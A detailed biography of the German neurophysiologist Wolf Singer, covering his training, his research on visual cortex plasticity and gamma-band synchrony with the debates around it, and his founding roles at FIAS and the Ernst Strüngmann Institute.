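# Wolf Singer: A Professional Biography

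## How did a medical student in Munich become a neurophysiologist?

Wolf Singer, born in Munich in March 1943, is a German neurophysiologist who studies how nerve cells and their networks work, largely by recording their electrical activity. He directed the Department of Neurophysiology at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt from 1981 to 2011. His best-known idea is that the brain joins the parts of a perception, such as an object's colour and outline, by making the nerve cells that respond to them fire at the same time. He trained as a physician and for a time treated patients while doing research.

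### Medicine, a seminar and a year in Paris

Singer enrolled in medicine at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich in 1962. *Wolf Singer Zeittafel*, a timeline from his publisher, Suhrkamp, dates the start of his studies to 1962 and his scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a national foundation for gifted students, to 1965. The CV in the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. mult. Wolf Singer* gives the same start date. Some accounts start his studies in 1965, probably through confusion with the year of the scholarship.

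Singer chose medicine as a kind of general education in nature, with psychiatry as a bridge to the humanities, but doubted the choice for years. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Growing up in Science with Wolf Singer* (2018), a profile written for a public interview, describes his detours into physics, which he found too remote from life, and philosophy, which seemed to him to rest too much on arbitrary positions. He returned to medicine after both.

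Singer found his direction in 1964 at a seminar on the neuronal basis of consciousness at the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry in Munich. The neurophysiologist Otto Creutzfeldt and the psychoanalyst Paul Matussek organised it. Singer came away thinking that the study of nerve cells could connect the physical brain with mental life. He asked Creutzfeldt whether he could write a thesis in his laboratory, and Creutzfeldt replied, "In principle yes, but you have to learn much more."

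Creutzfeldt was a natural person to ask. He had studied theology and philosophy before medicine (Wässle and Topp, 2022, *The neurosciences at the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen*) and then trained in Freiburg under Richard Jung, a founder of clinical neurophysiology. He was among the first to record from single cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. The University of Münster's *Biographical Notes on Otto Creutzfeldt* list Bert Sakmann, who later shared a Nobel Prize, among the other doctoral students in Creutzfeldt's laboratory.

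Singer began learning neurophysiology in Paris, more or less by accident. He had meant to use his scholarship in Cambridge, but his application papers went astray and he registered at the Sorbonne instead. The physiologist Pierre Buser had set up a graduate course in neurophysiology there, which was rare at the time, and Singer got in on Creutzfeldt's recommendation. He spent his mornings on placements in psychiatry and neurology and his afternoons in the laboratory.

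The sources disagree about which year Singer spent in Paris. Waldzell's short biography, *Wolf Singer*, places it in his third year of study, which suggests 1964–65, while Suhrkamp gives 1965–66. The later date is more likely, because the scholarship that allowed him to study abroad came in 1965 and he was back in Munich in 1966.

### The thesis: cutting the bridge between the hemispheres

Creutzfeldt then asked him to investigate whether the two halves of the brain need the nerve fibres that connect them to keep their electrical rhythms coordinated. The tool was the electroencephalogram, or EEG, which records the summed electrical activity of many nerve cells. A single cell's signal is too weak to show up in an EEG, so a visible wave means that a great many cells have become active together. This makes the EEG well suited to studying synchrony.

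Creutzfeldt sent Singer to Giovanni Berlucchi in Pisa to learn how to cut the fibre bundles that connect the two hemispheres of a cat's brain. The largest is the corpus callosum, and the smaller anterior and posterior commissures run beneath it. Creutzfeldt usually supervised this way, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics: he found a timely topic, left the student to organise the work, and made time for whoever knocked at his door.

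Singer recorded the EEG from matching areas on the left and right sides of the brain, before and after the operation, with and without anaesthesia. He also cut the massa intermedia, which connects the two halves of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In another test, he electrically stimulated the forepaws of anaesthetised cats and looked for the response on both sides of the brain.

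To compare the hemispheres, he laid the paper records on the floor, slid one along the other and counted how often their waves coincided, which is cross-correlation done by hand. If the two sides run in step, the count is highest when the records line up in time. If one side lags, the count is highest at the shift that cancels the lag. If the two are unrelated, no shift gives a much higher count than any other. Singer and Creutzfeldt published the work in German in 1969, and it is the first entry in the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's publication list, *Journals with peer review*. By then they could use a computer, an IBM 1130, and give the result as correlation coefficients, where 1 means that two records rise and fall together exactly, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one is the mirror image of the other.

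Cutting the fibres made no measurable difference to the coordination between the two sides of the brain. Their activity had shown little moment-to-moment agreement even before surgery. In the area for touch and in two other regions, the correlation coefficients varied between −0.25 and 0.25 within a single recording and averaged just above zero, and they did much the same afterwards. Larger events, such as sleep spindles (short bursts of waves typical of drowsiness and light sleep) and the change in the EEG when an animal rouses, occurred on both sides together before and after the operation. Since Singer had cut the direct routes between the hemispheres, the most likely explanation is that a common source lower in the brain drives both.

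In the visual area, however, the coefficient occasionally rose to between 0.5 and 0.8, which is strong agreement. These episodes didn't show up in the average, which stayed below 0.1.

This analysis was very unlikely to detect fast rhythms. The oscillation that Singer's group was to discover in Frankfurt two decades later runs at about 40 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. It would take up only three quarters of a millimetre on paper moving at 30 millimetres a second, a common speed for EEG machines. The wave is also much lower than the slow ones it rides on, and the inertia of the recording pens flattens it further. Anyone counting peaks by eye would therefore count the slow ones. A computer does little better with an unfiltered signal, because the large slow waves dominate the coefficient. The negative result was therefore sound for slow rhythms but left the question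 open for fast ones.

Singer passed his medical examinations and received his doctorate in 1968. The degree was the German medical doctorate, which students commonly earn by writing a thesis alongside their clinical training. It corresponds to an MD, although some biographies call it a PhD.

### Doctor or scientist

Singer's doctorate did not settle his choice between medicine and research. In 1969 and 1970 he worked in several clinics to obtain his licence to practise medicine, which he received in 1970. He saw patients in a medical practice twice a week and ran a neurology ward at the institute's clinic for a year, while continuing his experiments. He liked curing people, and medicine offered a secure income and regular satisfaction, which research did not.

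His experiments had meanwhile moved from the EEG to single cells in a different part of the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus. This relay in the thalamus passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Each cell there responds to light in one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. An on-centre cell fires when light appears in the middle of the patch, and an off-centre cell fires when light there disappears. Singer had begun to record from inside these cells, with an electrode fine enough to pierce one without killing it. The technique is difficult, but it can detect inhibition. An electrode outside a cell registers only the cell's impulses, whereas one inside also registers the voltage changes that keep it from firing.

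In 1970 he and Creutzfeldt reported that on-centre and off-centre cells in the cat's geniculate nucleus inhibit each other. In a paper he published alone that year, he described inhibition there between signals from the two eyes. The nucleus evidently did more than relay signals. But he could not determine with electrodes alone what purpose the inhibition served when an animal or a person was trying to see something.

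### Sussex: noticing a change

Singer went to the University of Sussex for 1970–71 to learn psychophysics, the measurement of how perception varies with the stimulus. He worked in Stuart Sutherland's psychology department on a European training grant for brain and behaviour research. He and the psychologist Bill Phillips made 12 predictions about how well an observer can detect changes in patterns that flash on, go off and come on again, and set out to test them in people and in the cells of cats.

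Suppose that a pattern of dots disappears for a moment and returns with one dot added. To notice the new dot, the visual system has to respond differently to it than to the returning dots. Given the mutual inhibition that Singer had found in Munich, the "off" response to each old dot and the "on" response to its return should interfere with each other if the gap is very short. The old dots then produce a weak signal, and the new one stands out. With a longer gap, the interference fades, so every dot produces a full response and the new one no longer stands out.

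*Function and interaction of on and off transients in vision I. Psychophysics* (Phillips and Singer, 1974) reported the tests on people, which the two had run at Sussex. For the companion paper, *Function and interaction of on and off transients in vision. II. Neurophysiology* (Singer and Phillips, 1974), they recorded from 65 relay cells in the cat's geniculate nucleus. They interrupted a spot of light for varying intervals and compared each cell's response with its response to a spot of the same size and brightness that simply appeared or disappeared. The difference between the responses at each interval measures how much information the cell supplies for telling a blink from a real change.

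The work implied that a limit on what people notice could originate in the wiring of a relay, before the signal reaches the cortex. This relied heavily on comparing species, since the observers were human and the cells were not. Also, of the 65 cells, 58 were of the X type, which tend to keep firing for as long as a stimulus lasts, and only seven were of the Y type, which respond most strongly to change and so were very important here. But the approach was new for Singer, because he could check one set of predictions against both a person's report and a cell's impulses.

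### A group of his own

When Singer returned to the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry, Creutzfeldt was no longer there, having moved to Göttingen in 1971 to direct a department at a new Max Planck institute. Singer joined Hans Dieter Lux's laboratory in 1972 and built an independent group there with grants from the German Research Foundation. With Lux he measured the potassium level in the fluid around nerve cells, which rises when the cells are active. In other experiments he stimulated the brain stem, which regulates wakefulness, and studied the effect on the geniculate nucleus, because an animal's alertness might alter what the nucleus relays to the cortex.

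He still did some research with patients. With Josef Zihl and other colleagues, he studied people who had lost sight in part of the visual field because of damage to the visual cortex. In 1980 the group reported that light shown in the blind area could still produce an electrical response in the skin.

In 1975 Singer completed his habilitation in physiology at the Technical University of Munich. This German qualification, earned after a doctorate, allows the holder to teach at a university and supervise doctoral students. It has no exact equivalent in the English-speaking world. The European Forum Alpbach's *DDr. Wolf SINGER* and the Mind & Life Institute both list a "PhD" from the Technical University instead. The US National Academy of Sciences correctly uses the Latin term *venia legendi*, permission to lecture. Suhrkamp gives 1975 as the start of his Frankfurt directorship, which is six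 years too early.

The group's most consequential work in these years was on kittens, whose visual cortex is still forming connections that depend partly on what they see. Singer and his colleagues restricted kittens' visual experience to a striped drum and later recorded from cells in their visual cortex. In 1976 he and a colleague reported unusually large receptive fields in cats with restricted visual experience. These cells responded to stimuli across a wider area of the visual field than the small patch that a normal cell responds to.

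The regular spacing of the stripes is the likely reason. When one stripe crosses a cell's receptive field, neighbouring stripes cross other receptive fields at fixed distances from it, and the cells with those fields fire at the same time. Such coincidences don't persist in an ordinary room, but in the drum the same cells fired together over and over. According to the Hebbian rule, named after the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active together. Connections between cells whose receptive fields were one stripe apart would therefore have grown strong enough for each cell to make the other fire, and each would have acquired the other's receptive field in addition to its own.

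The cortex had apparently recorded which events occurred together, so the timing of experience mattered as well as its content. But the result did not prove the rule. Young brains have more connections than adult ones and lose many of them as they mature, so the stripes may have only preserved links that normally disappear, without creating new ones. Nor did the result show that the receiving cell has to be active, which is central to Hebb's proposal. Singer studied that question with Josef Rauschecker, and in 1979 they reported in *Nature* that changes in the kitten's visual circuitry do depend on activity in the receiving cell. In a longer paper in 1981, they proposed "Hebb synapses" as a possible explanation for the effects of early visual experience.

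By the end of 1980 Singer had published 47 journal papers, most of them on the visual system of the cat. The Technical University made him professor of physiology that year, and in 1981 the Max Planck Society appointed him to Frankfurt. As he left, Creutzfeldt warned him not to let his department get too big.

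## What did Singer do as a Max Planck director in Frankfurt?

The Max Planck Society brought Singer to Frankfurt to help turn its Institute for Brain Research towards basic, non-clinical neuroscience. The institute traced its origins to a Berlin institute founded in 1914, and its two Frankfurt departments had close ties to medicine. Wilhelm Krücke ran neuropathology and also headed the neuropathology department at the university's medical school. Rolf Hassler, a neuroanatomist, chose targets deep in the brain for surgeons to destroy in patients with Parkinson's disease, chronic pain or compulsive disorders. Krücke retired in 1979, and Hassler was due to follow in 1982. Max Planck directors choose their own research, so two vacancies close together gave the Society an unusual opportunity to change the institute's direction, which it did on the advice of a commission.

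The Max Planck Society appointed Singer to direct a department of neurophysiology and Heinz Wässle to direct one of neuroanatomy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Prof. Dr. Heinz Wässle*, Wässle took a physics degree in Munich and then trained in neurophysiology from 1969 to 1972 at the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry, where Singer was also working. Wässle studied the retina and Singer the visual cortex, so together they covered the beginning of the visual pathway and its arrival in the cortex.

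The Max Planck Society appointed Singer a director of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in 1981, and he moved to Frankfurt the following year. The Society and the National Academy of Sciences date his directorship from 1981, whereas the institute's *History* dates it from 1982.

### What the new directors inherited

The break with clinical work soon caused a public quarrel. After he retired, Hassler continued to take part in brain operations in the institute's name. Such surgery for psychiatric conditions was increasingly controversial, and in 1983 Singer and Wässle refused to let him keep using the affiliation. The tabloid *Bild* attacked them for failing to support Hassler, who died in 1984.

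The institute's collections included brain tissue from people whom the Nazi regime murdered in its "euthanasia" programme. Two of the institute's earlier directors, Julius Hallervorden and Hugo Spatz, had studied the victims' brains between 1940 and 1945, and thin slices mounted on glass slides had come to Frankfurt with the rest of the institute's research material. In the 1980s the historian Götz Aly traced some of the slides to murdered children. In 1990 the Max Planck Society buried all the slides dating from 1933 to 1945 in a Munich cemetery and put up a memorial stone.

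The Society had selected the slides by date, so the burial did not establish who the victims were. The burial was also incomplete, and in 2015 Wässle found more brain slices in the Society's archives. In 2017 the Society began funding an independent research project on the victims, with 1.5 million euros over three years. Singer, by then retired, joined the institute's other current and former directors in publicly committing never to let this history be forgotten.

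Singer remained a director for three decades. A third department, neurochemistry, opened under Heinrich Betz in 1991. Singer served as president of the European Neuroscience Association, but he twice declined the presidency of the Max Planck Society because it is a full-time office and he wanted to continue his research.

### How experience changes connections

After the striped-drum experiments in Munich, Singer was left with the question of how activity produces lasting changes in the strength of connections between nerve cells, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. His Frankfurt group studied it with a procedure that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had introduced in the 1960s. In a normal kitten, most cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one eye for even a few days during a sensitive period early in life, most cells come to respond only to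 the uncovered eye. The covered eye remains healthy, but its connections in the cortex lose most of their influence.

The Hebbian rule could explain half of this. The open eye's signals help make cortical cells fire, so its connections should strengthen. But for a connection to follow the rule, something in it has to detect that the cells on both sides are active together. By the mid-1980s the best candidate was the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving cell that contains a channel for charged particles. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to the receptor, but a magnesium ion normally blocks the channel. The ion leaves only if the receiving cell is already strongly excited, so the channel lets particles through only when both cells are active. Calcium then flows in and starts the chemical changes that alter the connection.

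Andreas Kleinschmidt, Mark Bear and Singer tested the NMDA receptor's role in kittens and published the result in *Science* in 1987. They covered one eye and continuously infused a small region of visual cortex with a drug that blocks the receptor. In untreated cortex, the cells came to respond mainly to the open eye, as usual. Near the infusion, many continued to respond to both eyes.

This fitted the Hebbian explanation well, but the drug may simply have weakened the cells' responses. In 1989 Kenneth Miller, Barbara Chapman and Michael Stryker found that blocking NMDA receptors greatly reduces the responses of cells in the cat's visual cortex. A cell that barely responds to either eye has little activity to drive plasticity. So the kitten experiment showed that plasticity requires working NMDA receptors, but it could not separate their role in detecting coincidences from their role in ordinary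 signalling.

The Hebbian rule also didn't explain the other half of the shift, the covered eye's loss of influence, because the rule only strengthens connections. Alain Artola, Susanne Bröcher and Singer looked for what weakens them, using slices of rat visual cortex kept alive in a dish. They stimulated the incoming fibres with the same bursts of electrical pulses each time and varied how excited the receiving cell was, either by injecting current into it or by using a drug to reduce its inhibition.

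Their 1990 paper in *Nature* described two voltage thresholds in the receiving cell. Below the first, the bursts left the connection unchanged. Between the two, the same bursts weakened it for a long time. Above the second, where NMDA receptors become active, the bursts strengthened it. Theorists now call this the ABS rule, after the three authors' initials.

The rule could explain how a covered eye's connections to the cortex weaken. Its fibres still carry some irregular activity, unrelated to what the open eye sees. Much of this activity would arrive when the cortical cell is only moderately excited, and so would weaken the connection. The open eye's signals arrive together and excite the cell strongly enough to pass the second threshold. This plausibly explains the whole shift, but it requires extrapolating a long way, from electrical bursts in a slice of rat brain to days of ordinary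 vision in a kitten.

### A rhythm at 40 cycles a second

By Singer's account, his group first noticed late in 1985 that cells in the cat's visual cortex fired in bursts about 40 times a second (40 Hz) when the animal was shown a suitable pattern. Neuroscientists call rhythmic brain activity at roughly 30 to 90 Hz a gamma oscillation. Charles Gray, an American postdoctoral researcher, worked with Singer on the analysis.

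In *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* (1989), Gray and Singer used the same electrode to record the impulses of the few cells near its tip and the local field potential. The local field potential is the summed voltage of many cells in the surrounding tissue, rather like a very small-scale EEG. They moved bars of light across the receptive fields of cells in areas 17 and 18, two visual areas of the cortex.

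Both signals oscillated, with a peak near 40 Hz, and the cells tended to fire at a particular point in each wave of the field potential. This meant that many neighbouring cells were firing in step. The waves were largest when the bar had the orientation and direction of movement that the local cells preferred. Cells with the same preferred orientation lie together in columns running through the depth of the cortex, so the rhythm came from the column that the bar was exciting. A brain-wide rhythm, or interference from the equipment, would not have depended on the bar's angle.

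Gray and Singer also recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay that Singer had studied in Munich. They found no oscillation there between 20 and 70 Hz and concluded that the cortex generates the rhythm itself. In 1996 Sergio Neuenschwander and Singer did report synchronised oscillations in the cat's retina and geniculate nucleus, but mostly at higher frequencies, between about 60 and 120 Hz.

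In the other 1989 paper, published in *Nature* in March, Gray, Singer, Peter König and Andreas Engel showed that separate columns could oscillate together. On average there was no delay between them, even though signals take time to travel through the cortex. How well two columns synchronised depended on how far apart they were and whether they preferred similar orientations.

In the paper's most famous test, the two groups of cells lay 7 millimetres apart and had receptive fields that did not overlap. The groups did not synchronise when two bars moved across the fields in opposite directions, synchronised weakly when the bars moved in the same direction, and synchronised strongly when one long bar crossed both fields. The last two conditions put much the same stimulus in each receptive field, a bar moving in the group's preferred direction, but the two parts belonged to one object only in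 the last condition.

In 1991 Engel, König, Andreas Kreiter and Singer found the same synchrony between the two hemispheres of the cat's brain. It disappeared when they cut the corpus callosum. The same cut had not affected the slow rhythms Singer measured for his thesis, so only the fast rhythm depended on this direct connection.

### Telling groups apart by timing

These experiments mattered because they bore on the binding problem, the question of how the brain joins features that it processes in separate places into one perceived object. Singer proposed that cells signal that their features belong together by firing at the same time, an idea called binding by synchrony.

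Suppose a person sees a red vertical bar and a green horizontal bar. Four groups of cells respond, one each to red, green, vertical and horizontal. If the bars swap colours, the same four groups respond, perhaps at the same rates. The firing rates alone therefore don't show which bar is red.

Timing can. Two groups can both fire 40 times a second and still be half of a 25-millisecond cycle, or 12.5 milliseconds, apart.

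| Cells that respond to | Firing times when the red bar is vertical (ms) | Firing times when the red bar is horizontal (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 25, 50 |
| Vertical | 0, 25, 50 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 |
| Green | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 |
| Horizontal | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 | 0, 25, 50 |

Suppose a cell further along receives one input from the "red" group and one from the "vertical" group, and fires only if both arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other. It receives 80 impulses a second whether the red bar is vertical or horizontal, but it fires only when the bar is vertical. With a 5-millisecond window, one cycle has room for at most five separate objects. Real cells miss cycles and vary in their timing by several milliseconds, so the practical limit would be lower.

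The idea predated the recordings. The psychologist Peter Milner suggested in 1974 that synchrony could be "the unifying characteristic that ties the elements of a figure together". The review *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026) quotes this passage as one of the first proposals of its kind. Christoph von der Malsburg, a theorist then in Göttingen, developed a general theory in 1981 and wrote about it with Singer in 1988. The Frankfurt experiments contributed evidence that cortical cells do synchronise, and that what the animal sees affects which ones do.

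### Who was first?

Reinhard Eckhorn's group in Marburg published similar results in *Biological Cybernetics* in December 1988, before Gray and Singer's two full papers appeared in March 1989. The group described oscillations between 35 and 85 Hz in the same two areas of the cat's cortex, and also proposed that they link features of a visual scene.

In his account of the priority dispute, Singer dates his group's discovery to 1985, three years before Eckhorn's article. A 1987 conference abstract by Gray and Singer partly supports him, since it shows that they had announced oscillating responses in the visual cortex by then. It does not confirm the 1985 date or show what the Marburg group had already recorded. Eckhorn's group published the first full paper, after Gray and Singer had reported the finding publicly.

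### By-product or mechanism?

Sceptics replied that the rhythms might be a by-product with no function, since networks of cells that excite and inhibit one another tend to oscillate anyway. Ghose and Freeman (1992) observed that the function of many EEG rhythms was still unclear, and asked whether those in the visual system had one. They also found oscillating cells in the geniculate nucleus, which suggested that the cortex might only be passing on a rhythm from its inputs.

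Early attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results. In the same year, Malcolm Young and colleagues looked for such oscillations in the visual cortex of monkeys and found very few. Kreiter and Singer then recorded from awake monkeys and reported in 1996 that pairs of cells synchronised when a single bar activated them, but much less when two different bars did. Singer cites replications like this against the charge that the rhythm was peculiar to anaesthetised cats.

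Better evidence that synchrony relates to perception came from cats with a squint, which perceive only one pattern at a time when their two eyes see different ones. In 1997 Pascal Fries, Singer and colleagues showed each eye a different moving pattern and used the cats' eye movements to tell which one they perceived. Cells that responded to the perceived pattern became more synchronised and cells that responded to the suppressed one became less so, but their firing rates barely changed. So synchrony can follow what an animal perceives when firing rate does not. However, the cats were selecting between patterns, which isn't the same as joining the parts of a single pattern.

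Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon's "Synchrony Unbound", published in *Neuron* in 1999, is the most thorough statement of the critics' case. It argued that the hypothesis describes how the brain might label features as belonging together but not how it works out which ones do. It also doubted that a cortical cell could detect this label, because the cell has thousands of inputs and many impulses arrive together by chance. A cell with 1,000 active inputs, each firing 40 times a second at random, receives about 200 impulses in any 5 milliseconds, so a few synchronised inputs would make no noticeable difference. The objection is much weaker if a large share of the inputs synchronise, since as many as 1,000 impulses could then arrive in one 5-millisecond window of each cycle.

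Singer's plasticity research offered a partial answer to the first point. In 1992 Siegrid Löwel and Singer found that in cats with a squint, the long connections within the visual cortex mostly join columns that respond to the same eye. The two eyes of these animals rarely see the same thing at the same time, so columns for different eyes are seldom active together. Singer's group also found that these columns synchronise less than columns for the same eye. Experience could thus strengthen connections between cells whose preferred features usually occur together, and those connections could then determine which cells synchronise. This would work for familiar regularities, such as the continuation of a line, but it is harder to see how it would settle an ambiguous scene, where the same contours can belong to one object or to two.

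Two groups tested that case and got conflicting results. When two gratings of stripes slide over each other, people see either one moving pattern or two transparent surfaces, depending on the brightness where the stripes cross. Miguel Castelo-Branco, Singer and colleagues reported in 2000 that cells in the cat's cortex synchronised only when they responded to the same surface. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner ran a similar test in awake monkeys, recording from an area that specialises in motion. They found no relation between synchrony and whether the pattern looked like one surface or two. The species, the brain areas and the animals' state all differed, so the second study does not refute the first. But binding by synchrony is supposed to be a general mechanism, so a clear failure in an awake primate is strong evidence against it.

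A later objection rests on a 2010 finding by Supratim Ray and John Maunsell that the gamma rhythm in monkeys speeds up as image contrast increases. An object usually has parts of different contrast. If one part drives its cells at 40 Hz and another at 50 Hz, two groups of cells that start in step are half a cycle apart after 50 milliseconds and back in step only after 100, so their synchrony could not label the parts as one object for long.

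In *Cortical Dynamics* (2019), Singer defended the view that these changeable rhythms have a function. Cells in the cortex send signals onwards, back to earlier stages and to their neighbours, and he argued that the resulting complex dynamics support specific computations, including flexible binding. Changeability alone is a weak objection, since any signal that groups cells for a fraction of a second has to appear and vanish quickly. Systematic differences in frequency within a single object are a more serious problem.

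*Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (2026) treats that problem as part of the mechanism. On this view, groups of cells synchronise only when they are close enough together and their frequencies are similar enough. Differences in frequency then help to separate a figure from its background. Experiments and a computational model supported this account for textures. It keeps Singer's central idea that synchrony groups the parts of an image, but limits it to neighbouring parts with similar features, so grouping the parts of a red ball with a white stripe would need another mechanism.

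Singer concedes that causal evidence is scarce. Most experiments record synchrony and perception together, so they cannot show that one produces the other. Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025), in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal...*, intervened directly. Kreiter had worked on synchrony with Singer in Frankfurt. His group trained two macaques to attend to one object and ignore another, and electrically triggered single volleys of extra impulses in the visual area V2. These travelled to a later area, V4. Their effect depended strongly on when they arrived in V4's gamma cycle. Those that arrived at the right moment made V4 cells fire and the monkeys perform worse.

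The same volley had different effects at different points in the gamma cycle, which is strong evidence that gamma rhythms are more than a by-product. But the experiment concerned attention, and it supports "communication through coherence", a theory that grew out of binding by synchrony. In this theory, one group of cells influences another most when its impulses arrive at a receptive moment. No comparable experiment has shown that changing the synchrony between two groups of cells makes an animal see their features as one object or as two.

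## How did he help found FIAS and the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, and what has he done since retiring?

While still a Max Planck director, Singer helped to set up two more research institutes in Frankfurt. The first, the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS), grew out of a shortage of theorists. Neuroscientists were recording from more and more cells at once, and the city was about to get a Brain Imaging Center, which opened in May 2004 with Singer on its board. Brain scanners repeatedly measure activity at many thousands of points. Explaining such data takes mathematical models of how the parts of the brain interact, but Frankfurt had few theorists, and they were scattered among experimental groups.

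### A chair that no faculty would house

Singer applied to the Volkswagen Foundation, a large research funder, for a chair in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematics and simulations to study the nervous system. International reviewers supported the proposal, and the foundation agreed to fund the chair for five years, but neither the biologists nor the physicists at Goethe University Frankfurt would house it. Singer calls what followed "a rather strange story" in *Research speedboat*, the university's history written for the institute's twentieth anniversary.

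The nuclear theorist Walter Greiner was meanwhile asking the university for more theoretical physicists. Its president, Rudolf Steinberg, wanted small, independent institutes around the university that could change direction quickly, which he called "research speedboats". An institute for theory in all the natural sciences suited everyone. Singer and Greiner founded FIAS with the physicist Horst Stöcker, the university's vice-president for research, and named it after the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

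The founders started with about 5 million euros from donors including the Volkswagen and Hertie foundations and companies such as Merck and Siemens. This was enough to run five junior research groups for five years, at most about 200,000 euros a year for each. They received 250 applications, and all five researchers they chose later became professors. By June 2005 they had raised about 15 million euros, again to be spread over five years, and FIAS had nine fellows, according to Physics Today's *Private Donations Fund Theory Institute in Germany* (2005).

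FIAS is a non-profit foundation under civil law. Goethe University is its legal founder, and the university's president sits on its board of trustees, but the institute manages itself. It can therefore hire a theorist without first persuading a faculty that the subject belongs there, the obstacle that had stopped Singer's chair. But its fellows had little job security, because their contracts lasted three or five years and the founders had no permanent income to offer them. The state of Hesse helped by paying the rent and adding a bonus to every research grant FIAS won. In 2007 the institute moved into its own building, which the patrons Karin and Carlo Giersch had put up in nine months.

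Singer argued for the institute on the scientific grounds that different complex systems have much in common. He told Physics Today that polymers, the immune system and neural networks all consist of many components that organise themselves into ordered states, so theorists can describe them with the same kind of mathematics. Greiner was wary of "interdisciplinary blah blah blah" and wanted depth. Shared equations didn't guarantee lasting partnerships, and a venture into complex financial systems, for example, ended.

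Singer dates the founding of the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS) to October 2003, but most CVs give 2004, including *Professor Dr Wolf Singer* from the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. FIAS uses both years. Its history lists its establishment by Greiner and Singer in 2003 and the start of its work as a separate, later event, while its anniversary programme, *Let's celebrate together*, counts from 2004. Most likely, the founders set it up in 2003 and it began operating in 2004. If so, FIAS is slightly older than the Brain Imaging Center, and Singer was planning for data before the center's scanners had produced any.

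In 2024 FIAS had 150 fellows and staff and had won around 100 million euros in research funding since its founding. Its researchers now work in the life sciences, physics, geosciences, neuroscience, computer science and artificial intelligence. A single scientific director has replaced the board on which Singer and Greiner served. The physicist Eckhard Elsen took over that post in 2022. Singer remains a senior fellow.

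### The Strüngmann gifts

The Ernst Strüngmann Institute began with a telephone call in March 2006. Andreas and Thomas Strüngmann, twin brothers who had sold their generic-drug company Hexal to Novartis the year before, wanted to support research in honour of their father, Ernst. They planned an endowment of 100 million euros and later raised it to 200 million. An endowment can pay for research indefinitely if it spends only the returns on its capital, so it offered the security that FIAS lacked, since FIAS had to collect its money from many donors.

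The Strüngmanns' money first rescued the Dahlem Workshops, a series of meetings that had brought researchers from different fields together in Berlin since 1974 but was in danger of closing. In October 2006 the workshops became the Ernst Strüngmann Forum, with Singer as founding director. Participants examine a problem from the viewpoints of several disciplines. According to the Forum, the aim is to find gaps in current knowledge and ways to fill them, and participants need not agree. Singer was still on its scientific advisory board in 2026.

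The Ernst Strüngmann Institute for Neuroscience (ESI) followed on 12 September 2008, again with Singer as founding director. It studies how nerve cells interact to produce higher functions such as perception, memory and attention. The brothers were its sole shareholders, and their foundation funded it. An institute that depends on one family risks having its donors choose the scientists or protect weak research, so ESI adopted the Max Planck Society's rules. It was legally independent but selected its scientists and evaluated their work by the Society's criteria, as the Society's *Associated Institute* explains. Hesse helped to pay for the new building and provided the land under a hereditary building right, a long lease that lets the holder build on someone else's land.

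Pascal Fries took over as the first regular director in 2009. He had written his doctoral thesis in Singer's department, where he worked on the experiments with squinting cats, and he later developed the theory of communication through coherence. The Max Planck Society had appointed him a scientific member in 2008. This outside judgment was important because Singer, the institute's founding director, had trained him.

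The arrangement lasted until the end of 2025. In 2024 ESI was suddenly without leadership, and Lothar Willmitzer, a plant biologist and retired Max Planck director, stepped in as acting director. According to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Regine Kahmann received the Communitas Prize from the Max Planck Society* (2026), he stabilised ESI in a tense situation and under intense media scrutiny, and he also received the Communitas Prize. Fries has led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen since 2024.

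On 1 January 2026 ESI became a full Max Planck institute. It had 85 staff in June. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute (2026) announced that the family's foundation has promised 138 million euros over the next ten years. This will cover most of the running costs. Although the institute was meant to run on private money, the Max Planck Society now pays the rest, and Hesse contributes the share that German states owe for Max Planck institutes on their territory.

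Willmitzer was still leading ESI as managing director in June 2026, while the Society searched for permanent directors. A search commission had identified several candidates, and two had gone before the section of the Society that assesses them. The Society's president, Patrick Cramer, told Singer at that month's handover ceremony that the institute would not exist without him (Cramer, 2026, *Rede des Präsidenten der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*).

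### Research after retirement

Singer retired from his directorship in 2011, at 68. He became director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research and a senior fellow at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute (ESI), where he has continued to run a laboratory. By 2026, ESI's *Singer Lab* page listed him as a guest scientist.

Singer's later research is about recurrent networks, in which units feed signals back to one another, so that the network's activity depends on its own recent past. The cortex has many such loops. He compares a recurrent network to a pond where stones land at different times and places. Their waves overlap, and until they fade, the pattern on the surface contains information about every stone. His earlier work on binding by synchrony concerned which cells fire together, and his later work concerns what a network can compute with the whole pattern of waves.

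If the comparison holds, the visual cortex should retain traces of what an animal has just seen. Danko Nikolić, Singer and colleagues tested this before his retirement by flashing letters of the alphabet at anaesthetised cats and recording from about 100 cells. In 2009 they reported that the response to a new letter contained about as much information about the previous letter as about the new one. Yang Yiling, Singer and colleagues found a similar fading trace in awake monkeys in 2024. A brief, unrelated flash could revive it. The trace appeared even when the monkeys had no need to remember the picture, so it probably comes from the circuits themselves rather than from a deliberate effort to remember.

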